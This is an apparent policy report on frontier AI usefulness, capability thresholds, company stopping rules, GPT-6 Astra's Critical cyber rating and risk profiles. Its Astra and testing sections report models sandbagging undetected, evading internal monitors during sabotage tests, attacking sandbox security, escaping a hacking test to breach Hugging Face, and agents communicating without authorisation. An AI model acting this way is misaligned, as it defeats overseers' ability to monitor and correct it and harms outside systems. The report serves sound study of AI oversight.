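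GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21 respectively.

DeepSeek cost only about 75 cents a problem, which makes it cheaper per correct answer. But nearly half its answers were wrong, and a physicist who can't tell which ones must check them all. An agent that is almost always right needs only occasional checks, so for that physicist the difference between 27 and 49 correct answers is much larger than it looks. However, Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once and without help. They believe that a researcher who looked at the output and asked for corrections, as someone making full use of existing models would, could substantially raise the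 accuracy of even the weakest agents.

The next model can add almost nothing on problems of this kind, because only one of the 50 remains unsolved. Further gains would have to come from other parts of physics. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at swapping a hopeless problem for an easier one that is just as interesting. Models could also improve at reasoning about unfamiliar theories. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the conditions of published theories and set problems about the consequences. The five models tested solved between 18.6% and 74.4% of these problems without outside sources. Tools helped four of them, but conceptual errors remained.

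Extra results are worth less if nobody has time to check them. Gusev and Bernal Neira had this problem with their own agents, and they cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. Among the scientists whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend over a quarter of the time they save checking its output. A capability gain that makes the output more trustworthy would help them more than one that only produces more of it.

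### What buyers choose

Customers' behaviour is another indicator of usefulness. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales of 62 frontier model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one piece of text. The median version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took roughly four fifths of the lost share.

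How quickly a frontier version loses its share of use depends heavily on the task. Its share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but doesn't decline in translation. The translation result is some of the best evidence that models can become good enough for a particular job, while the programming result is good evidence that they aren't yet good enough for every job.

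But a loss of market share is weak evidence of how large the improvement was, because when switching takes almost no effort, a slightly better model can take most of the customers. The marketplace was also growing so fast that the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned about as much as it had at the start. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, and people elsewhere seem more attached to the models they already use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of services that run open-weight models, found that the most requested models were still DeepSeek-V3 and R1, more than a year after R1 came out.

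Evidence on whether users will pay more for better models is also mixed. *State of AI* (2026), which analyzed 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, found that total demand responded little to price. Many users would pay extra for quality, while hobbyists moved to cheaper models. In a survey of 69 paying ChatGPT users for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 43.5% said they would keep their plan if its price rose by 25%. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Fable 5 a step change that could help him in new ways, but thought its slowness and price often made it the wrong choice.

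Revenue is also a poor guide to social value. It includes sales taken from rivals, and it leaves out the benefit that customers usually get beyond what they pay. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that rivals lose about $3 for every $4 of this unpaid benefit. Because the benefit exceeds the loss, they infer that, if companies' strategies stay as they are, the race to build better models attracts too little investment.

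This is a serious argument against the view that competition alone makes companies build too much. But the comparison counts only customers and competing developers. If each $4 of free benefit also caused more than $1 of harm to outsiders, for instance through cyberattacks, the conclusion would reverse. Whether developers should go further can therefore depend on harms that don't appear in sales records.

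### How far cheaper models lag

The value of a new frontier model also depends on how good the cheaper alternatives are. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. In July 2026 the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored about five points below the best closed model. Running all the tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2 and $5,631 with Fable 5. For someone whose work resembled those tests, the closed model offered a modest improvement at nearly eight times the cost.

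The best open models aren't always very cheap. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with weights scheduled for public release, came out that month and ranked third on the index. It was nearer the frontier, but running the same tests on it cost $2,437, and it was slower than its rivals.

The gap was much wider on the physics problems, where the two open-weight models solved about half as many as GPT-6 Astra. Chandra and colleagues did not test Kimi K3, which might have done better. Still, a single figure for how far open models lag would mislead either physicists or people with ordinary questions.

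The lag also closes over time, at least for any fixed level of ability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu find that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mainly because new models arrive rather than because old ones get cheaper. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost $30 next year and $9 the year after. Many people may therefore come to use an ability that only a few can afford when a frontier model first offers it. Counting only this year's customers underestimates the model's marginal usefulness, which should include those later benefits so far as they depend on training it.

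### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

A model that finds flaws in software lets the software's maintainers repair them, but it can also show an attacker where to break in. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. When the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it in November 2026, the ledger showed that AI was finding flaws faster than people were fixing them.

Suppose a project's maintainers can repair 10 flaws a week. An existing model finds 50 a week, and a new one would find 100. The maintainers would still repair only 10, so the backlog would grow by 90 a week instead of 40. Defenders would gain almost nothing unless some of the extra flaws were serious enough to repair first. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and doesn't have to wait for the maintainers.

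The result would be different if the new model also wrote repairs that people could check quickly. Raising the number of repairs from 10 a week to 30 would be very useful, even if the model found no more flaws than before. Paying for more maintainers might achieve the same thing without a new model. So calling a model "better at cybersecurity" is too vague to show marginal usefulness, and its developer should say which part of the work it speeds up.

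The usefulness of a capability gain also depends on who can use it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, which security teams can apply to use with fewer restrictions, scores 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Most customers of Fable 5.2 can't use this kind of ability freely. When its safeguards flag a cybersecurity request in most Claude applications, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. For those requests, ordinary customers get nothing from the gain, while the developer still has to protect a more dangerous model from theft and misuse. A sound estimate would count only the benefits people can get under the access the developer plans to allow.

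### Judging a gain before it exists

Marginal usefulness is a valuable criterion because it requires a developer to explain what a capability gain is for. A laboratory that wanted a larger model for science would have to name the tasks that existing agents fail at, even with good tools and expert help. It would also have to show that better data or more reviewers couldn't solve the problem more cheaply. Some proposals would easily meet this standard, but others would turn out to need a better product or more staff instead of a more capable model.

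Forecasting is harder. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues wrote that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond AI agents, which was true of the agents they had tested. Despite the 2.5% score, the next year's gains were substantial. The study's direct comparisons between agents were a better clue to future progress, since newer models generally did better even though they all failed nearly every project. Such comparisons can reveal progress below the pass mark, but they don't show when a model will reach it.

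Developers can't choose exactly which capabilities a training run will improve. A run meant to make a model better at science may also make it better at hacking, and the model's most valuable use may be one that nobody anticipated. Any forecast of a run's value may therefore be too high or too low. Even a large benefit doesn't settle whether to proceed, because the same run may have created a danger that outweighs it.

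The developer that sells a model also does much of the testing. It has access to the model before anyone else and decides which results to publish. Anthropic does publish some unflattering results. Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4%, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on one of two scores for office work. But a developer that wants permission to continue has a reason to choose tests that make its new model look necessary.

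Independent testing is the natural remedy, but it is slow and expensive when people have to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators. One reason is that judging a design properly requires operating the professional software used to make it, a skill the agents still lacked. A regulator who relied on such a judge could have overestimated GPT-5.5's usefulness by a factor of nearly three.

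## Dangerous-capability thresholds

A very useful model can still be too dangerous to train or release, and an estimate of its marginal usefulness doesn't measure that danger. AI companies' safety frameworks focus on danger by setting capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt.

Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in METR's first comparison, in August 2024, used capability thresholds.

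### From a harm to a duty

A company sets a threshold in four steps. It first names a harm serious enough to plan for, then works out what ability would let a person, or the model acting alone, cause that harm. Next, it designs tests for that ability. Finally, it commits to a response if the tests find it, such as adding safeguards, restricting who can use the model, or halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a danger only if the harm would be severe, meaning that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must also be able to describe a plausible route to the harm and measure the ability behind it. The harm must be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of ability currently meet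 these criteria, and OpenAI defines two levels for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
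| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level needs effective safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

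To judge whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set beforehand, and it can ask experts to investigate further. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, distinguishes two kinds of threshold in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer added no safeguards. A model that crosses it gets closer scrutiny. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" is the standard the model must then meet, with its safeguards working, before the developer trains it further or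 releases it.

Suppose a model has PhD-level knowledge of biology, and its developer fears that it could help someone make a weapon. The model has crossed the enabling capability threshold. If the developer can show that would-be attackers cannot get that help from the model, it may still meet the threshold for release. Crossing a capability threshold therefore obliges the developer to justify going further, but seldom rules out doing so.

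Companies describe dangerous abilities in much more detail than they describe the standard for going ahead. OpenAI's table of abilities runs to two pages, but its test for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind's test is whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". With standards this vague, two people could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it passes.

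The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several ways to set a threshold. Computing power is easy to measure, but a limit based on it would miss small models with dangerous abilities and catch large ones without any. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. This is closer to what people care about, but risk is much harder to estimate. The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise between the two.

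Companies also disagree about which capabilities need thresholds. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves out persuasion because it doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, although the company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic lists thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but no separate one for cyberattacks. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold without crossing any of another's.

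### The companies' rules on stopping

The four companies' current rules on stopping are quite different, and three of the companies have reworded earlier promises.

OpenAI's original rule, from December 2023, allowed it to develop a model further only if the model scored "high" or below after safeguards, on a risk scale that ended in "critical". Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it must still put safeguards in place that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI writes the standard for ending the halt, and its own leadership decides whether the model has met it.

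Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the 2023 commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says there that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

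Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. In other situations, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Outsiders can therefore no longer identify a dangerous capability at which Anthropic has promised to stop. Anthropic openly acknowledges the change and argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

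If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside Google. The framework states that this requirement does not apply to internal use or further development. For models that greatly accelerate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development.

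Google DeepMind's main condition for further training is that the model's weights are secure. It recommends a security level for each threshold but can accept a lower level that it judges adequate, for example because other developers apply the same level to similar models. Its rules for accepting risk do not require it to halt. A condition on external release would not have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face, although Google DeepMind's separate rules on misaligned systems might have.

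Meta used to promise that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger. In April 2026, it announced a new version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it significantly updated and more rigorous. The corresponding sentence in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises to implement the measures in a table and no longer mentions stopping. Meta's obligation therefore depends on what the table prescribes for that level of risk, and the missing words alone do not prove that Meta has dropped its promise.

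### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI first applied its rule to a real case in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

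OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, expecting to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The published rules therefore lacked a standard for ending a halt when OpenAI first needed one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. When it was published, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new security rules, but a significant amount of other work was waiting for safer computing environments.

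On 28 August the company restarted a large training run it had paused. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI did not announce that its model had reached this level until 1 September, when it also announced the protections it had chosen. Before a formal finding, the framework requires the company to start preparing safeguards, and OpenAI clearly did so. But the framework also calls for extra protection during the development of any model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, and some training continued for more than three weeks after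 the warning. If OpenAI had made the same finding on 7 August, the rule would have required a complete halt until the company had specified the new standard.

OpenAI says it used those weeks to gather more evidence. Even so, how much the rule requires depends on the date of the rating, which the company being rated chooses. Under a stricter rule, the halt would begin as soon as the developer could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. That would sometimes stop work on a harmless model, but developers would no longer benefit from reaching a conclusion slowly.

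The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws. When experts tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

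OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack someone and against Astra attacking someone without being told to. To reduce the first risk, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests using prompts designed to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it would not be enough alone. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time with Astra (1 − 0.915^10), and almost always with Sol.

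This is why companies combine several protections. If a second system caught 99% of the requests that Astra wrongly accepted, someone making ten attempts would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. With a thousand attempts, the chance would still be about 57%, so the company also needs to notice suspicious accounts and stop them. OpenAI uses separate systems to detect misuse and makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. At launch, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to give defenders wider access later.

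OpenAI relied on better training and closer monitoring to address the second danger. In one set of tests, it tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI also checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and its systems can stop a task automatically. The company estimated in its August post that monitoring its research systems used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

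Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may also mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI notes that it had told the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI was releasing its most dangerous model when one of the main ways to monitor it had become less reliable.

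On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which concluded that its independent test results supported the Critical rating for both models. Both had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so the cost would deter few attackers who obtained the model without its safeguards.

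The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. But the network was well protected, and nobody had planted a way in. The result is good evidence that Astra belonged at the Critical level. It cannot show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release, because the institute tested the models without them. It also appeared 89 days after customers began using Astra.

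### Sanders's letter and the companies' position

In his August letter to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Sanders demanded an immediate halt and quoted the companies' own promises to stop. His argument has force because the companies had presented these promises as a reason to trust them with dangerous technology. If a company sets a condition for stopping and that condition is later met, the public can reasonably expect the company to stop.

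OpenAI's framework still contained its instruction to halt, but Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional commitment six months earlier, and Meta had reworded its own in April. Sanders also asked the companies to stop all frontier development for as long as AI remained dangerous, which none of them had ever promised. Their frameworks tie a halt to a particular model and to missing safeguards, so development may resume once the safeguards are ready.

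OpenAI says it will slow down when its protections fall short and continue when it judges them sufficient. Anthropic takes a similar position but relies less on fixed thresholds. On 30 November it postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

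No incident or threshold triggered Anthropic's decision to delay training, and no rule required it. Anthropic will use its own judgement to decide when training begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers' choices can change the size of AI's risks, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. Nolan reports that Amodei still considers a complete pause unrealistic and undesirable.

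### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

To predict what a company will do, outsiders need to know how firm its promises are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined this for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 criteria, weighting some more heavily than others, and recorded the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

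Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve companies would score 51%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. Copying would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers thresholds, where the combined best practices would score only 28%.

Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should commit the company to pausing if it cannot put the required protections in place. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and often left it unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They accept that flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders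 little to check before something goes wrong.

The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's interruptions in August were costly, while a company with better-written rules might ignore its own rules. The assessment also predates the 2026 revisions, so Anthropic's 34% applies to its earlier policy, which still contained the old commitment.

Vague wording can have legal advantages too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a promise to consider halting is much harder to violate than a precise promise to halt. A company that feared the law would therefore have more reason to weaken its promises than to keep them. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at 0.01% of the roughly $10 billion that Raffel cites for OpenAI's training costs.

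### How well thresholds work

Capability thresholds have an important advantage over a general promise to be careful, because outsiders can test the same ability and check the rating, as the UK institute did for Astra. Writing a threshold in advance also makes later changes visible. Anyone can compare Meta's two sentences or Anthropic's two policies, which would be impossible if the companies had only decided case by case. Because each threshold concerns a particular harm, engineers also know what their safeguards have to prevent.

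Tests can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model can break into 5% of well-protected systems. If a developer tested it on 20 such systems, it would fail on all of them about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and the developer might conclude that the model was safe. An attacker who used it against 1,000 systems would break into about 50. Larger tests are less likely to miss the ability, but realistic ones are expensive and take time.

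Better tools can also reveal abilities after testing ends. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models. Astra is also skilled at hiding deliberate underperformance. If a future model did this without instructions, a low score would be weak evidence that it lacked the ability. OpenAI's framework calls for a cautious upper estimate in such a case, but that estimate would rest largely on judgement.

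At the other extreme, a test stops being informative once models pass it every time. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not show how much further its ability went, and success on the UK institute's hardest network no longer distinguishes the two Astra models. Thresholds can also stop being informative. OpenAI has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so a model ten times as capable as Astra would receive the same rating. Unless the new framework adds another level, OpenAI cannot use its thresholds to judge when the next gain in hacking ability has gone too far.

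Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions correct honest mistakes. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, proved hard to define, and the company revised it twice in those months.

One condition for crossing that threshold is that AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If computing power and methods together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. In July Anthropic clarified that faster research alone would not meet this condition if the overall pace of progress stayed the same. For example, if AI doubled researchers' output while new ideas became twice as hard to find, progress would continue at its old speed. Anthropic reasons that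 such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. But AI could by then be doing half the work, and people might find it much harder to follow what it was doing.

Companies need to be able to revise their thresholds, because a definition from 2023 may not fit the models of 2026. But the company proposing the change also profits from a weaker rule. An outside body could approve revisions, or a new threshold could apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. Either arrangement would let a company correct its mistakes without raising a threshold that its next model was about to reach.

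The Astra case also shows how safeguards can turn a halt into a delay. That is sensible if the safeguards work, since the halt was meant to prevent harm. But OpenAI only had to decide whether the protections were sufficient, not whether a model that could attack well-protected systems was worth having. A company that has already paid for the training has a strong reason to conclude that its protections are sufficient. GPT-6.2 Astra, also a Critical model, followed within three months.

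Finally, a pure capability threshold ignores a model's benefits. It treats a model that could speed up the search for new medicines the same as one that writes slightly better advertisements, if both cross the same threshold. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that stays below every threshold gets no such scrutiny, and the company may keep making it more capable even if the extra capability is of little use to anyone.

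## Risk profiles and limits on acceptable risk

A model's risk profile is the set of harms it could cause, with the likelihood and severity of each under given safeguards and access. It depends on what the model can do, which capability tests show, but also on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, how defenders respond, and what the model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

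The risk a model poses depends on more than its abilities, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a public model for a serious cyberattack. Safeguards stop 99% of them, which leaves 10. With the model's help, one of those 10 manages to launch an attack, and defenders block half of all attacks. The expected result is one successful attack every two years.

Suppose the developer also gives 200 vetted organisations a version of the model without safeguards. Each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing control of its account to an attacker. At the same success rates, this leads to one successful attack every hundred years on average. The unprotected version is more dangerous in the wrong hands, but it adds a fiftieth as much risk because so few attackers can reach it.

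If the model were stolen and all 1,000 would-be attackers had a copy without safeguards, about 50 attacks a year would succeed. Even a 1% yearly chance of such a theft would therefore add as much expected harm as all misuse of the public version, so a developer that studied only the public version would miss about half the risk.

A company can't fill in all these numbers alone. It knows its model best, but government bodies often know more about attackers and defences. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, recommends that public institutes supply that part of the estimate.

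### One model with two risk profiles

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went on general sale, but certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are routed to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes Anthropic's warning that without safeguards, abilities in these areas "could be misused to cause serious damage".

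The safeguards greatly limit what most customers can do. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tasks as the weaker model, Opus 4.8, but thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

| Harm | How it could happen | Severity | Evidence on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker gets past Fable 5's safeguards, takes over a Mythos 5 account or steals the weights | From one company's losses to many deaths | Fairly good for common cyberattacks, poor for rarer attacks |
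| Loss of control | The model pursues a goal nobody gave it, or pursues an assigned goal by harmful means | From damaged computer systems to human extinction | Poor, with a few minor incidents and no severe ones to learn from |
| Economic disruption | Employers replace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs | Lost income for many people, partly reversible | Mixed, because employment records are good but causes are hard to separate |

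Restricting access and refusing requests mainly reduce misuse. They do much less to prevent loss of control, because the developer's own staff run the model in tests and research. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that misconfigured tests had already let Anthropic's models reach and affect outside systems. Better training, monitoring and isolation would do more to prevent loss of control.

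None of these measures does much about economic disruption, which comes from ordinary, permitted use. The World Internet Conference cites Bank of Korea research that found employment among Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries, which is consistent with companies using AI in place of junior staff. But the study could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring, and Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to the decline.

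A risk profile can also change between versions. Fable 5.1 belongs to a generation with stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic kept most of Fable 5's restrictions but began to allow searches for flaws in source code, which helps people who maintain software and may also help some attackers. Anyone relying on the June profile would have had to redo the misuse row.

### Danger during testing

A risk profile that began on release day would have missed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they also broke into parts of the company's own research systems. No human directed the attack. An unreleased research model did most of it, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

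Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation, although each was supposed to work in isolation. Testing one agent at a time would probably have underestimated what they could do together.

No customer could use the research model, so it was very safe in terms of access. But OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do, and the response was slow. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The attackers obtained only limited private data, so the harm was small compared with the catastrophes that safety frameworks describe.

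Testing for dangerous abilities can therefore create some of the danger it is meant to detect. Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing risk repeatedly, starting before pretraining with an estimate of what the model will be able to do. On that schedule, a developer would have to show that its test environment was secure enough before testing whether the model could break out of it.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

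A risk profile describes the danger, but a decision-maker also needs a risk threshold to decide how much of it to accept. A threshold covers both likelihood and severity, such as "no more than a 0.1% chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills over 1,000 people." "No attack that kills over 1,000 people" only describes what to avoid, because no developer can reduce the chance to exactly zero.

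*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using such limits to decide where to set capability thresholds. The developer or regulator first states the acceptable risk. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. They use it to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on capability tests, which are much more reliable than risk estimates.

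If, for example, 50 groups a year would attempt such an attack and safeguards stopped 90% of them from getting useful help, five would remain. To stay within the 0.1% limit above, the model could give each of the five at most a 0.02% chance of success. Testers would then look for the test score that corresponds to that much help, and the developer would set its capability threshold there.

If better safeguards stopped 99% of the groups, the developer could allow a more capable model, one that gave each remaining group a 0.2% chance. If there were 250 groups instead of 50, the original threshold would be five times too lax. A capability threshold set without a risk model still depends on facts like these, but nobody has written them down.

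Koessler and colleagues see several other advantages to risk thresholds. A common unit such as expected deaths lets a company compare its limits for biology and hacking, which might otherwise allow very different levels of risk. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it. A risk threshold also lets the company find the cheapest effective safeguard, while a rule that names particular safeguards can go out of date.

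Even so, until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. This is sensible, but a company can easily ignore a limit that only informs its decisions. One of their suggestions would give the limit some force by requiring the company to notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds it. The board or regulator could have the power to veto the next step.

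### How other industries limit risk

Koessler and colleagues take much of their proposal from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would have an average of one such failure a century.

The British nuclear industry uses two limits for the yearly risk of death that each plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding protections until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Critics call this standard vague and say it can discourage useful innovation.

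Some regulators are stricter about large disasters than about the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. The Dutch nuclear industry limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000, and the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so for an accident that kills 100 people it is 1 in 10 million.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable yearly probability | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
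|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

Under the Dutch rule, an accident that kills a hundred times as many people must be ten thousand times less likely. For a disaster that killed all eight billion people, the formula would give a limit of about 1 in 60 billion trillion per year. Nobody could show that any activity met that limit, and the Dutch regulator did not write the rule for extinction. Limits on AI risk should still be stricter for larger disasters, but this formula is not suitable for setting them.

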